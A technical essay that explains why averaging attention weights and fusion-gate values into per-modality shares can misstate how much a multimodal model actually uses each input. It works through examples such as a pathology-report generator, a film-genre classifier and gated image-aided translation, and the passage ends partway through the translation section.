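# Averaged attention and gate weights as measures of how much a multimodal model uses each input

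## Attention weights, fusion gates and how they become one number per modality

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes more than one kind of input, or modality, such as text together with images or audio. Such models answer questions about photographs, judge the mood of a speaker in a video and draft reports from medical images. The people who build and use them often want to know how much a model uses each modality, for instance whether one given both a scan and a patient's record used the scan at all.

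Many multimodal models contain attention weights, which set how strongly one part of the input feeds into another, and fusion gates, which scale one modality's representation against another's. These values seem to show how much the model uses each modality. A single input can produce millions of them, so researchers average them and report the result as each modality's contribution, such as 60% image and 40% text. This figure, the modality share, takes little extra compute because it needs no retraining and no second run of the model. Whether it measures actual use depends on what the weights multiply and what information the averaging discards.

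### Attention in a transformer

Most current multimodal models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. A token may stand for a word, a piece of a word or a small square patch of an image, and the model represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original model). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Attention is the step within a layer where tokens exchange information.

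For every token the model computes three further vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update token $i$, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token $j$, divides by a constant, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the results and divides each by their total. This yields the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$. They are never negative, and for a given token $i$ they sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

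$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. In matrix form, for all tokens at once, this is the usual $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$.

A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The original model had eight per layer. Vaswani and colleagues wanted several heads so that the model could draw on different kinds of information at different positions, which a single head would average together. A researcher who then averages the weights over heads loses these distinctions in the measurement, even though the model itself keeps them.

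The heads' outputs do not replace the token's vector. The layer adds them to it, and the route by which the old vector travels on unchanged is the residual path. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the attention step in a form that makes the parts easy to see. With the residual path included and normalisation left aside, the update is

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^{h}_{ij}\, f^{h}(x_j)$$

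where $h$ runs over heads and $f^h(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's output matrix has transformed it.

The weight is only one of two factors in each term, so a large weight on token $j$ adds almost nothing if $f(x_j)$ is close to zero. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that this happens in practice by running 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, and comparing the weights with the lengths of the weighted vectors. Earlier work had found very large weights on the separator token, a meaningless marker that ends a passage, but had also found that changing those weights did not affect the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues' explanation is that the weight and the length of $f(x_j)$ largely cancelled for separators, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. A token that receives large weights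 but contributes little to the output is called an attention sink.

The term $x_i$ has no attention weight, so the information already in a token's representation reaches the next layer without being counted in any average of attention weights.

A token's vector also carries information from other tokens. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, a 2026 paper on how value vectors depend on depth, describes the input to each layer as accumulating this information through all the attention layers below. Only the vectors entering the first layer hold nothing but their own token. Ten layers up, the vector at the position of the word "dog" may hold a good deal of information about the picture of the dog, but an attention weight on that position is still counted as attention to text.

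### Fusion gates

A fusion gate is a more direct way to combine modalities. The model first turns each modality into a vector, often called a stream, and then multiplies the streams by learned numbers before adding them up. Arevalo, Montes-y-Gómez and colleagues (2017), in *Gated Multimodal Units for Information Fusion*, proposed an early and much-copied version. Their task was to predict a film's genres from its poster and a plot summary, and for it they released MM-IMDb, a dataset of 25,959 films. With $x_v$ for the visual features and $x_t$ for the textual ones, the Gated Multimodal Unit computes

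$$h_v = \tanh(W_v x_v), \qquad h_t = \tanh(W_t x_t)$$
$$z = \sigma(W_z [x_v, x_t]), \qquad h = z \odot h_v + (1-z) \odot h_t$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between zero and one, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate $z$ is therefore a vector with one number per feature. For the same film, feature 12 can come almost entirely from the poster and feature 13 almost entirely from the plot. The model computes $z$ from both modalities, so the gate on the poster depends partly on the plot.

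A feature-wise gate like this one has hundreds of values per input, while a scalar gate has one per modality. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026) uses a scalar gate, which produces one weight each for text, audio and vision for every video clip. A scalar gate needs no averaging over features, but it cannot mix modalities differently for different features.

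Gates also differ in whether raising one modality's weight must lower another's. Sigmoid gates are independent unless the designer ties them. Arevalo and colleagues tie them as $z$ and $1-z$ when there are two modalities, but with more than two they give each modality its own gate, and all the gates can be high or low at once. A softmax gate imposes this trade-off on any number of modalities because its weights sum to one. It can set these weights once per clip, as in the three-weight model above, or separately for every feature.

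A gate weight, like an attention weight, doesn't measure the size of what it multiplies. In the 2017 unit, the tanh function keeps every entry of both streams between −1 and 1, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Other designs have no such bound. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations via Class-Wise Adaptive Modality Fusion* (2026) discusses an emotion-recognition model with a feature-wise softmax gate, and warns that a modality can contribute heavily because its activations are large, even when its signal is noisy or corrupted.

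### From many weights to one share

The recipe for a modality share is nearly the same everywhere. Take all the attention weights $A^{(l,h)}_{t,j}$, where $l$ is the layer, $h$ the head, $t$ the token that receives information (in a text generator, usually the word it is about to produce) and $j$ the token that supplies it. Sum over the supplying tokens that belong to modality $m$, then average over everything else:

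$$S_m = \frac{1}{L\,H\,T}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{j \in m} A^{(l,h)}_{t,j}$$

For a gate with $d$ features, the average is over features instead of layers and tokens. Averaging the results over the test cases then gives the published number.

Each symbol in the formula stands for a choice, such as which layers to include, and papers do not always report these choices. *Buried in Textual Debt* (2026), which concerns multimodal agents, sums attention over image tokens, averages it over heads and calls the result the visual attention ratio. It reports that the ratio is high in the first few layers and falls sharply with depth. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, report the opposite pattern for PaliGemma-3B, a vision-language model with 18 layers: attention to the image stays low for most of the network and peaks near the end. The two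 papers differ in models, receiving tokens and scaling, so their results need not conflict. But averaging over the first four layers or the last four could lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

Then there is the choice between a total and a per-token mean. An image often takes up far more tokens than a question does, so it can collect most of the attention while each patch receives very little. Shanbhag and colleagues define their score as the total over a modality's tokens, yet their plot across layers shows mean weights: between 0.0047 and 0.0061 for text, and between 0.0002 and 0.0009 for vision before a late peak of 0.0013. On that scale text is far ahead. PaliGemma-3B has 1,024 image tokens by their count, though, and 1,024 times 0.0009 is 0.92, which would give the image nearly all of the attention in that layer. (The peak multiplies out to 1.33, which is impossible for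 weights that sum to one, so the plotted mean probably rests on some other token count or scaling.)

Leaving tokens out also changes each modality's share. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its weight on a separator, 0.3 on text and 0.1 on the image. An analyst can legitimately count the separator as text, which gives 90% text and 10% image, or drop it and rescale, which gives 75% text and 25% image.

The order of averaging matters when outputs differ in length. If a model writes a 10-word report with an image share of 0.9 and a 90-word report with a share of 0.5, the average over reports is 0.70 and the average over words is 0.54.

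A mean weight may not describe any individual case. A mean near one third can come from a model that always blends three modalities evenly, or from one that picks a single modality per clip and varies which one it picks. In the three-weight model for video clips, no modality had a mean gate weight above 0.53 in any of nine configurations. On UR-FUNNY, a humour dataset built from TED talks, the means were 0.372 for text, 0.310 for audio and 0.318 for vision. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* takes such figures as a sign that the model integrates its inputs, but it also describes a clip from another dataset, a cheerful greeting with plain wording, on which the gate gave about 90% of the weight to audio.

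Finally, weights that must sum to one are only relative. Softmax weights sum to one however useless the inputs are, so a modality may receive 70% of the weight while contributing almost nothing, and the weights can never show that none of the inputs mattered. Some variants don't have this limit. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses one that adds an extra term to the denominator, so the weights in a head can sum to less than one and the head can switch off. Independent sigmoid gates can also all fall towards zero together, but rescaling them into percentages removes that information.

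### Allocation, contribution and reliance

Three different quantities tend to be called "contribution". Allocation is how the weights are distributed over inputs or streams. Contribution, in the stricter sense, is how much an input or stream adds to an internal vector or output score, given the size and direction of the weighted vectors as well as the weights. Reliance is how much the output changes when someone removes, replaces or blocks the input.

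A small invented example shows how they differ. A model receives sound, text and an image, and answers "yes" if its final score is above 0.5. A single attention head produces the whole score, reading from one token per modality. The text token has taken in a lot of information from the image in an earlier layer. To keep the arithmetic simple, the attention weights stay fixed when an input changes.

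| | Audio | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight (allocation) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Effect of the value vector on the score, per unit of weight | 0.1 | 5 | 1 |
| Weight times effect (contribution) | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Score after replacing this input with a blank (originally 1.17) | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| Answer after the replacement | yes | yes | no |

Audio has most of the attention weight, and the text token adds most of the score. Replacing the words changes little because the new token still takes in information from the image in the earlier layer, so the text token's effect falls only from 5 to 4. Replacing the image removes the image token's own contribution of 0.10 and cuts the text token's effect from 5 to 1, so the answer flips. The answer depends only on the image, which has the smallest attention weight.

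Real models show similar gaps. In *PQFA*, Wang and Shang (2026) trained a film-genre classifier on MM-IMDb with a feature-wise gate much like the one from 2017. Text and image exchange information through attention before the gate. On average, the gate gave more weight to the image stream, although text was the more informative modality in tests with missing inputs. Wang and Shang consider these results compatible because the gate combines two streams that are already mixed, and text can contribute before the gate or through the minority of features that favour text. They also found that gate values varied widely across features, while the averages for single films clustered slightly on the image side, so the per-film mean hid most of the gate's behaviour.

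Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, measured something close to all three quantities in one set of models. They gave four open vision-language models prompts containing several photographs and a question about only one of them. For each of a model's 1,152 heads, they first checked whether the right photograph received the most attention. It did in 87% to 92% of cases for the best heads, while the median head was close to the chance level of 18%. They then trained a small classifier on each head's output, the weighted sum of value vectors, to see whether the right photograph could be identified from that output. This tests for recoverable information, which is related to contribution but not quite the same. Only 35 to 47 heads ranked in the top 100 on both tests.

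Park and colleagues measured reliance by setting the outputs of chosen heads to zero while the models answered yes-or-no questions about sets of 2 to 50 images. Removing heads that passed both the attention-pattern test and the output test lowered accuracy most consistently. Removing heads that passed only the attention-pattern test had a modest, less consistent effect, and removing heads that passed only the output test had little more effect than removing random heads.

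The same experiments provide the best evidence that attention can carry a strong signal about which image matters. On a separate benchmark with ten candidate images, the attention of a single well-chosen head identified the right one 79% to 84% of the time, compared with 57% for CLIP, a standard model for matching images to text. But only a few of more than a thousand heads carry that signal, and an average over all heads weights them equally.

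### From film posters to vision-language models

Arevalo and colleagues averaged gates in the paper that introduced the Gated Multimodal Unit, to find out which modality influenced each genre more. For each genre, they took the test films to which the model had assigned it, averaged a selection of gate features for each film, and counted the films whose average fell on the visual side of 0.5. By this measure, text had more influence on most genres, except Animation and Family. The researchers considered this consistent with the scores of models that used only one modality. That holds for Animation, where the poster model had an F-score (a measure of accuracy from zero to one) of 0.61 and the plot model 0.43. But for Family, the plot model scored slightly higher, at 0.50 against 0.46.

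Firmer support came from an artificial task in which a hidden switch decided which of two inputs carried the useful signal. The gate's value correlated perfectly with the switch. But the model was a single unit, nothing mixed the inputs before they reached it, and one input in each example was pure noise. A gate's value is most likely to reflect how much a model uses each input under these conditions, which large models rarely meet.

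In *MISA*, Hazarika, Zimmermann and Poria (2020) later used averaged attention weights to measure how much language, vision and sound each contributed to predicting the sentiment of video clips. Their model makes two vectors per modality, one for what the modalities share and one for what is particular to each, and lets the six vectors attend to one another. They averaged the six-by-six table of attention weights over the test set and read each column as one vector's contribution to the fused result. By this measure, the three shared vectors contributed about equally. Of the modalities, language contributed the most, and the contributions of the other two varied by dataset.

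In the same paper, the correlation between predicted and human sentiment scores on the MOSI dataset was 0.761 for the full model, 0.756 without vision, 0.732 without audio and 0.041 without language. The attention map correctly ranks language first, but readers could not have inferred from three roughly equal shared vectors that the model was close to useless without it. Hazarika and colleagues attribute the dominance of language partly to clean manual transcripts and a strong pretrained text encoder, and caution against generalising beyond these datasets.

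*Bi-Bimodal Modality Fusion for Correlation-Controlled Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Han, Zadeh and colleagues, 2021) puts gates inside the transformer layer. A "retain" gate scales a modality's existing features on the residual path, and a "compound" gate scales what it receives from the other modality. Both are feature-wise sigmoids and need not sum to one. The paper plots the gates for a few clips and offers the hypothesis that a modality whose compound gate exceeds its retain gate is the less important of the pair. It does not test this, but it reports that removing the gates lowered accuracy on a seven-point sentiment scale from 54.8% to 53.9% and left the correlation with human scores almost unchanged (0.767 with gates, 0.768 without). Because the gates affect the predictions so little, their values are weak evidence for ranking the modalities.

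Researchers have continued this practice despite a long dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output. It has spread to medicine, where SCOUT, a generator of pathology reports, averages its gates over words, heads and features. In 2026, Shanbhag and colleagues applied the same approach to vision-language models. They took the attention from the last token of the prompt, averaged it over heads, summed it by modality and averaged over images. They concluded that PaliGemma-3B relies mainly on text through most of its layers and draws more on the image only in the late ones.

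Shanbhag and colleagues also tested the effect of switching heads off, whereas many papers of this kind include no intervention. They ranked heads by mean attention to image tokens, switched off the top ones, and used a second model to judge the results. The proportion of captions rated accurate fell from 83% to 81% with 5 heads off, 78% with 10 and 66% with 20. For answers to questions about the image, the proportion rose from 68% to 72% with 5 and with 10 heads off, then returned to 68% with 20. They treat the two sets of results together as causal evidence that these heads matter. The caption results support that conclusion, but the answer results do not, and with only 100 to 200 images the four-point rise may be noise.

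## A pathology report generator that averages its gates over words, heads and features

*Semantic Context-aware mOdality fUsion Transformer (SCOUT)* (Singh, Kapse and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that drafts pathology reports from whole-slide images, the scans of stained tissue that pathologists use to diagnose many cancers. The model combines three streams through a fusion gate, and the paper averages the gate's values into one share per stream. It gives the formula for this average and also reports how well the model writes with fewer inputs, so readers can compare the shares with those results.

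### Three streams from one slide

SCOUT first cuts the tissue into patches of 512 by 512 pixels. A pretrained image model called CONCHv1.5 turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers that captures local detail such as the shape of cells and glands. These vectors feed the patch stream.

For the slide stream, a second pretrained model, TITAN, condenses the whole slide into a single vector that should capture the overall architecture of the tissue. TITAN takes the slide's CONCHv1.5 patch vectors as input rather than the image itself.

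The concept stream starts from a list of features that measure how strongly the slide shows each term in a fixed diagnostic vocabulary, such as "comedo necrosis" or "signet-ring cells". A language model proposed the terms and experts revised them. *GECKO* (Kapse, Pati and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that produces these features. A text encoder turns the description of each concept into a vector, and an image encoder turns each patch into a vector in the same space. The cosine similarity of the two vectors measures how well the patch matches the concept. GECKO then selects the most salient patches, rescales their scores and averages them into one list for the slide. Its main advantage is that it needs only the slide, whereas rival methods pair the slide with gene activity or a second stain.

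All of SCOUT's information about a particular patient comes from one image. The concept descriptions add outside medical knowledge, but they are the same for every patient. Singh and colleagues call the three streams modalities, but SCOUT has only one modality if the word means a distinct kind of input.

The streams become still more alike inside the encoder. Each encoder layer updates the patch vectors $P$ by self-attention and by convolutions over neighbouring patches, and then makes two modified copies of them. The slide copy is

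$$S = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(P \odot (1 + a\,\gamma(s)) + \beta(s)\big)$$

where $s$ is the slide vector, $\gamma(s)$ and $\beta(s)$ are a learned scale and shift for each feature, and $a$ sets the strength. This technique has the name feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM. The concept copy uses the same formula with the concept vector in place of $s$. The layer then averages each copy over all patches, and these averages become the slide and concept vectors for the next layer. From the second layer on, even the vectors that do the modulating are averages of modified patch features.

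The slide and concept streams that reach the report writer are therefore sequences of scaled and shifted patch vectors. They also overlap before the encoder, because the initial slide vector combines TITAN's output with a vector from GECKO. GECKO is trained to bring its vector closer to the concept features of the same slide.

### From 92,160 weights to three shares

The decoder writes the report one token at a time. In each decoder layer it reads from the three streams by attention, which gives one vector per stream, and a learned matrix projects each of these vectors. The model splits the results into $H$ heads of $d_h$ features. Writing $R_{t,h,m,r}$ for the projected value at token $t$, head $h$, stream $m$ and feature $r$, the gate computes

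$$\alpha_{t,h,m,r} = \mathrm{softmax}_m\!\left(\frac{z_{t,h,m,r}}{\tau}\right), \qquad F_{t,h,r} = \sum_m \alpha_{t,h,m,r}\,R_{t,h,m,r}$$

A small network produces the scores $z$ from the decoder's current state and all three stream vectors. The temperature $\tau$ is a learned number that starts at 1. The softmax runs over the three streams, so their weights sum to one for each token, head and feature.

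SCOUT's vectors have 768 features in all, however many heads divide them up. A report of 40 tokens thus has 40 × 768 × 3 = 92,160 gate weights in one decoder layer. Singh and colleagues take the gates of the last decoder layer and average them for each report:

$$\bar{\alpha}_m = \frac{1}{T\,H\,d_h}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{r=1}^{d_h}\alpha_{t,h,m,r}$$

They apply this to the 741 test cases they set aside from REG 2025, a public collection of slides and reports. The patch stream has a share of about 0.5 to 0.6, the concept stream 0.25 to 0.31 and the slide stream 0.14 to 0.22. They conclude that the decoder did not collapse onto a single stream. The average supports that much, because a weight of zero would mean that a stream adds nothing at that point, and no stream has a share near zero.

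Singh and colleagues describe the shares as measures of how the model allocates its representation. They write that these "should not be interpreted as causal explanations of individual predictions", and that establishing a causal role would take experiments that intervene on the streams. An earlier version of the paper called the gate weights "an explicit measure of modality importance". The current version is more cautious, but its figures still label the shares as contributions, and its discussion attributes the largest one to "patch-derived information". That phrase fits all three streams, since each consists of patch features.

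### Averaging over features

The average can mislead because it counts every feature equally, regardless of the size of the value that the gate multiplies. In an invented example, two streams each have a small first feature and a large second one, and the patch stream gets most of the weight on the small feature.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the feature in either stream | 0.1 | 4 | |
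| Gate on the patch stream | 0.9 | 0.1 | mean 0.5 |
| Gate on the other stream | 0.1 | 0.9 | mean 0.5 |
| Patch gate times size | 0.09 | 0.40 | total 0.49 |
| Other gate times size | 0.01 | 3.60 | total 3.61 |

Both average gate shares are 0.5, but the patch stream supplies 0.49 of a summed magnitude of 4.10, or about 12%. Swapping the two gates would raise that percentage to 88% without changing either share.

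Multiplying each average gate by the average size of its stream would not repair this. The mean of a product differs from the product of the means by a covariance:

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_r \alpha_r\,|R_r| \;=\; \bar{\alpha}\;\overline{|R|} \;+\; \mathrm{cov}(\alpha, |R|)$$

In the example, the first term on the right is 1.025 for both streams. The covariance is −0.78 for the patch stream and +0.78 for the other, and it can't be recovered from the averages, so any correction for stream size has to be made for each feature before averaging. Even then, magnitude only partly determines a stream's contribution, because two streams can add values of opposite sign to the same feature, and the matrix after the gate may amplify some features and give others almost no weight.

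### Averaging over words

A pathology report contains many words that follow from the format and a few that give the diagnosis. This imbalance is especially strong in REG 2025, which Lee, Oh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation*. They drew on the records of five institutions, whose reports differed in structure, terminology and language, and rewrote every report to a single template that gives the organ, the procedure, the type of tissue change and, where it applies, the grade. One system's output for a prostate sample lists the cancer type, the "Gleason score", the "grade group" and the "tumor volume". A model can learn those labels from the template but needs the slide for the values. This system gave a tumour volume of 90% where the reference had 50%.

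Suppose a 40-word report has 36 template words with a patch gate of 0.5 and 4 diagnostic words with a patch gate of 0.1. The average is

$$\frac{36 \times 0.5 + 4 \times 0.1}{40} = 0.46$$

A reader who sees an average of 0.46 would conclude that patches matter about as much as everything else, although the patch gate is nearly closed whenever the model names a finding. If the patch gate were 0.9 on the diagnostic words instead, the average would be 0.54. Reversing the gate on the words that matter most to a doctor therefore changes the average by 0.08, less than the width of the range that Singh and colleagues report for the patch stream.

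Scores for whole reports have the same weakness. In another prostate case from Lee and colleagues, three systems reported tumour volumes of 15%, 50% and 90% when the reference was 5%. All three still received about 0.975 out of 1 on the benchmark's ranking score, because everything else in their reports was right.

SCOUT has gates for each word, so an analyst could average them separately for the diagnostic words. That average would be more useful than the share for the whole report, but it would still only measure how the model allocates weight among its inputs.

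### Averaging over heads

Averaging over heads can hide specialisation. If one head in a model puts 95% of its weight on patches and 5% on concepts, and a second does the reverse, the average is 50% each. A model whose two heads always split their weight evenly has the same average. Switching off the second head would remove 95% of the total weight on concepts in the first model, but only half of it in the other.

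One head can also influence the next word far more than another, because SCOUT joins the heads' outputs after the gate and multiplies them by another learned matrix.

### The attention maps

Singh and colleagues average attention in much the same way to show where on the slide each stream draws its information. For stream $m$ and position $i$ on the slide, they average the last decoder layer's attention weights over words and heads:

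$$M_m(i) = \frac{1}{T\,H}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(m)}_{t,h,i}$$

The figures show the three resulting maps beside the three shares for the same patient. Singh and colleagues interpret the maps as showing where each stream focuses and the shares as showing how strongly the decoder combines the streams. They note that the maps emphasise different regions.

The maps lose information about individual words just as the shares do. If one word of a 40-word report has 80% of its attention on a small area of dead tissue and the other 39 words have 1% each there, the map shows about 3% for that area. A map also doesn't reflect its stream's share. Its attention weights sum to one whether the gate then gives the stream 0.6 or 0.15, so a stream with a small share can have a map as bright as one with a large share.

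SCOUT's concept map shows the decoder's attention to a set of modified patch vectors, averaged over every generated word. In each encoder layer, one concept vector for the whole slide scales and shifts every patch, so any difference between two positions in the concept stream comes from the patch features. A bright spot therefore doesn't show that the model detected a concept there. A map of the scores that GECKO computes for each concept in each patch would show where the concepts match.

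### Paths around the gate

Residual paths carry information past SCOUT's gate in two places. If $D$ is the decoder's vector for the current token and $E_m$ the encoder's output for stream $m$, then, leaving normalisation aside,

$$\tilde{D}_m = D + \mathrm{Attention}(D, E_m), \qquad D' = D + \mathrm{Fusion}(D, \tilde{D}_p, \tilde{D}_s, \tilde{D}_c)$$

In the first equation, each vector entering the gate already contains $D$, which holds information about the words generated so far. A gate weight of 0.6 on the "patch" vector therefore applies to that information as well as to what attention has just added from the patches. In the second equation, $D$ also passes directly to the next step, without a gate weight.

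This matters most for words that the model can predict from the text alone, such as "score" after "Gleason". The gate cannot give all three streams zero weight, so it still distributes a total weight of one among them, and the average counts these words like any others.

The residual path also matters because the shares come from the last decoder layer only. SCOUT has four transformer layers, and each decoder layer has its own gate. If the first three decoder layers took everything they used from the concept stream, that information would reach the fourth as part of $D$. The fourth layer's gate could then put almost no weight on concepts even though the report depended on them heavily. The model stores the gates from every layer, so comparing them would be easy, but even the full set would not measure the information carried between layers on the residual path.

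### A training penalty on the gates

SCOUT's gate weights do not simply settle wherever they help the model write the best reports. Singh and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda_g\;\mathbb{E}_{t,h}\Big[-\sum_m w_{t,h,m}\log w_{t,h,m}\Big]$$

Here $w_{t,h,m}$ is the gate weight on stream $m$ for word $t$ and head $h$, and $\lambda_g$ sets the penalty's strength. The expression in brackets is the entropy of the three weights, which is highest, at about 1.10, when they are equal and zero when one stream has all the weight. Training therefore favours uneven gates, which Singh and colleagues want so that the model's selections are "confident, but not strictly exclusive" and easier to interpret.

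The simplest way to lower the entropy is to lower the temperature $\tau$. If the patch, concept and slide streams have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, their weights are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at a temperature of 1, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 0.5. The patch stream's share grows by about a third even though the scores have not changed.

The model can also produce the same output with different gate weights if the sizes of the projections change to compensate. Suppose, for simplicity, that the gates are 0.6 for patches, 0.2 for concepts and 0.2 for slide on every word. Multiplying the patch projection by 3, dividing the concept projection by 3 and changing the gates to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 leaves the fused vector and every report unchanged, but concepts now appear to dominate. The entropy is also unchanged, so the penalty is the same for both versions. Real gates vary from word to word, which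 makes the compensation inexact, and weight decay during training discourages very large projections. Still, gate shares depend partly on how the model happens to split the scale of each stream between its gate and its projection matrix.

*SpatialMind* (2026), which adds geometric information to a vision-language model, uses the same entropy term with the opposite sign, rewarding high entropy so that the gate does not settle on one source. In *BioLangFusion* (2025), which combines models of DNA, mRNA and protein, the weights sometimes stayed almost uniform, so a penalty like SCOUT's was added to make them less even. A reader who compared the published weights without knowing about these terms could mistake an effect of the loss function for a finding about the data.

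*UniOMA* (2026), a robot-perception system that combines vision, force and the robot's sense of its own position, uses an entropy term to spread out its weights. With the data and sensors unchanged, adding the term lowered the largest weight from 0.83 to 0.63 on one dataset and from 0.52 to 0.46 on another. On the second dataset, it also more than tripled the weight on force, from 0.03 to 0.11.

Changing the weights also doesn't always affect performance much. In the humour-detection experiments of *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion*, one configuration reached 74.7% accuracy with learned gates, 75.0% with fixed weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and 74.9% with equal weights. On another dataset, learned gates scored 1.3 points higher than equal weights.

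SCOUT's shares cannot even show whether its penalty worked. The middles of the published ranges are roughly 0.55, 0.28 and 0.18, fairly close to an even split, and that average could come from gates that always blend the streams or from gates that always select a single one. The average entropy of the individual gates would distinguish these cases, but an analyst has to compute it before averaging the weights.

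### The shares beside the ablation

Singh and colleagues also trained reduced versions of SCOUT on REG 2025. They scored the reports by their overlap with the reference, using three metrics. BLEU-4 measures shared sequences of up to four words, METEOR matches single words and allows for synonyms, and ROUGE-L measures the longest shared sequence.

| Inputs | How the model combines them | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
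|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches only | – | 0.7281 | 0.5334 | 0.8341 |
| Patches, slide, concepts | Concatenation | 0.7554 | 0.5551 | 0.8545 |
| Patches, slide, concepts | Modulation, then concatenation | 0.7614 | 0.5511 | 0.8577 |
| Patches, slide, concepts | Modulation, then gates | 0.7797 | 0.5677 | 0.8739 |

Adding the slide and concept features by plain concatenation raises BLEU-4 by 0.0273. Modulation adds another 0.0060, though METEOR falls slightly. Gated fusion adds 0.0183. The patch-only model reaches 93% of the full model's BLEU-4, while the patch stream has only 50% to 60% of the gate weight in the full model.

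These figures do not contradict each other, but neither can be calculated from the other. The shares describe a single trained model, while each row of the table describes a different model. A model trained on patches alone can learn to extract from them some of what TITAN and GECKO would have provided, since both start from the same slide. Its score measures how well a system can do without the extra features. Reliance is how much the full model would lose if those features were removed after training, which the score does not measure.

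The scale of BLEU-4 also makes it hard to compare with gate shares. On REG 2025, a model earns much of its score by reproducing the template, and a gate share has no comparable baseline. The full SCOUT model scores 0.78 on REG 2025 but only 0.16 and 0.14 on two other collections, whose reports are less uniform or noisier. A change of 0.03 could reflect many small differences in wording or a few wrong diagnoses.

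Finally, the table provides no way to rank the streams, because it includes no model that lacks only the slide features or only the concepts. Its results therefore can't be compared with the concept stream's lead over the slide stream. Removing the patch features would not help, because the other two streams consist of modified patch vectors and would disappear too.

The last row does show that the gated version writes better reports than concatenation. But the gated module also adds its own projections and another feed-forward step, so the gain may not come from using different weights for different words. A direct test would keep the trained model and replace its gates with their average, as *Backbone-Conditional Behavior of Modality Gating in Multi-Modal Prostate MRI Segmentation* (2026) does for prostate scans.

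### A film classifier with its gates on the weaker side

SCOUT's streams come from a single source. PQFA, a film-genre classifier by Wang and Shang, takes two separate modalities, a plot summary and a poster. Its gate has one value for each of 128 features. Simulated quantum circuits then process the fused vector, but they play no part in the gate.

The gate gives the image side more weight on average, but a text-only model reaches a Micro-F1 of 63.9 and a poster-only model reaches 32.6. Micro-F1 is an accuracy score pooled over all genre labels, here out of 100. The trained gated model scored 68.3 with both inputs present. When Wang and Shang blanked the poster for 90% of the test films, the score fell to 64.2. When they blanked the text for 90% of the films instead, it fell to 37.0.

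Wang and Shang attribute the mismatch to the streams mixing before the gate. In each layer, the text stream first takes in information from the image stream, and the image stream then takes in information from the updated text stream. Removing the text therefore damages both streams, regardless of which one the gate weights more heavily. For this reason, Wang and Shang call the gate values "routing weights" and say they do not measure the causal importance of the raw text and images.

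Some invented numbers make the arithmetic plain. Let the text-side vector be 90% text and 10% image, and the image-side vector 70% text and 30% image. With a gate of 0.4 on the text side and 0.6 on the image side, the amount of text in the fused vector is

$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.78$$

The gate favours the image side by 60 to 40, and 78% of what passes through it is text.

This account is plausible but untested, because the experiments do not measure how much text information each of PQFA's streams contains. One test would be to block the exchange between the streams in the trained model, record the new score, and then blank each input again. If text matters mainly because it enters the image-side vector, blanking it should now cause a smaller drop relative to that new score than it did before.

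Wang and Shang's other results suggest that the gate's exact values matter much less than whether text is present. They trained a version that averages the two vectors, which is the same as fixing every gate at 0.5. Without the quantum circuits, this version scored 66.9 and the learned gate scored 67.6.

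## Translation gates that closed on the image

SCOUT's gates must divide a fixed total among three streams, but a gate that scales only one modality can shut that modality out completely. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, built a gate of this kind for multimodal machine translation, which uses a related picture to help translate a sentence. The picture should help with words such as "bank", which French translates as *banque* or *rive* depending on the meaning. Many researchers had reported better translations after adding pictures, but others had found that such systems did almost as well with the wrong picture. Wu and colleagues wanted a component that would show directly how much a model used the picture.

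### The gate and its average

Most of the experiments use Multi30k, a collection of photographs with English captions and their translations. It has 29,000 training examples, and Wu and colleagues translated from English into German and French. Their main model, Gated Fusion, has a text encoder that turns each word $t$ into a vector $h_t$ of 128 numbers. A pretrained image classifier, ResNet-50, describes the whole picture in 2,048 numbers, which a learned matrix reduces to a vector $v$ of 128. For word $t$ and feature $r$, the model then computes

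$$\Lambda_{t,r} = \sigma\big((Wv + Uh_t)_r\big), \qquad h'_{t,r} = h_{t,r} + \Lambda_{t,r}\,v_r$$

The decoder generates the translation from the vectors $h'_t$. The text enters these vectors unscaled whatever the gate's value, and the image reaches the decoder only through the gate.

To summarise the gates, Wu and colleagues add up every entry in a test set of $M$ sentences and divide by the number of features $d$ times the total number of words $V$:

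$$\bar\Lambda = \frac{1}{d\,V}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\sum_{r}\Lambda^{(m)}_{t,r}$$

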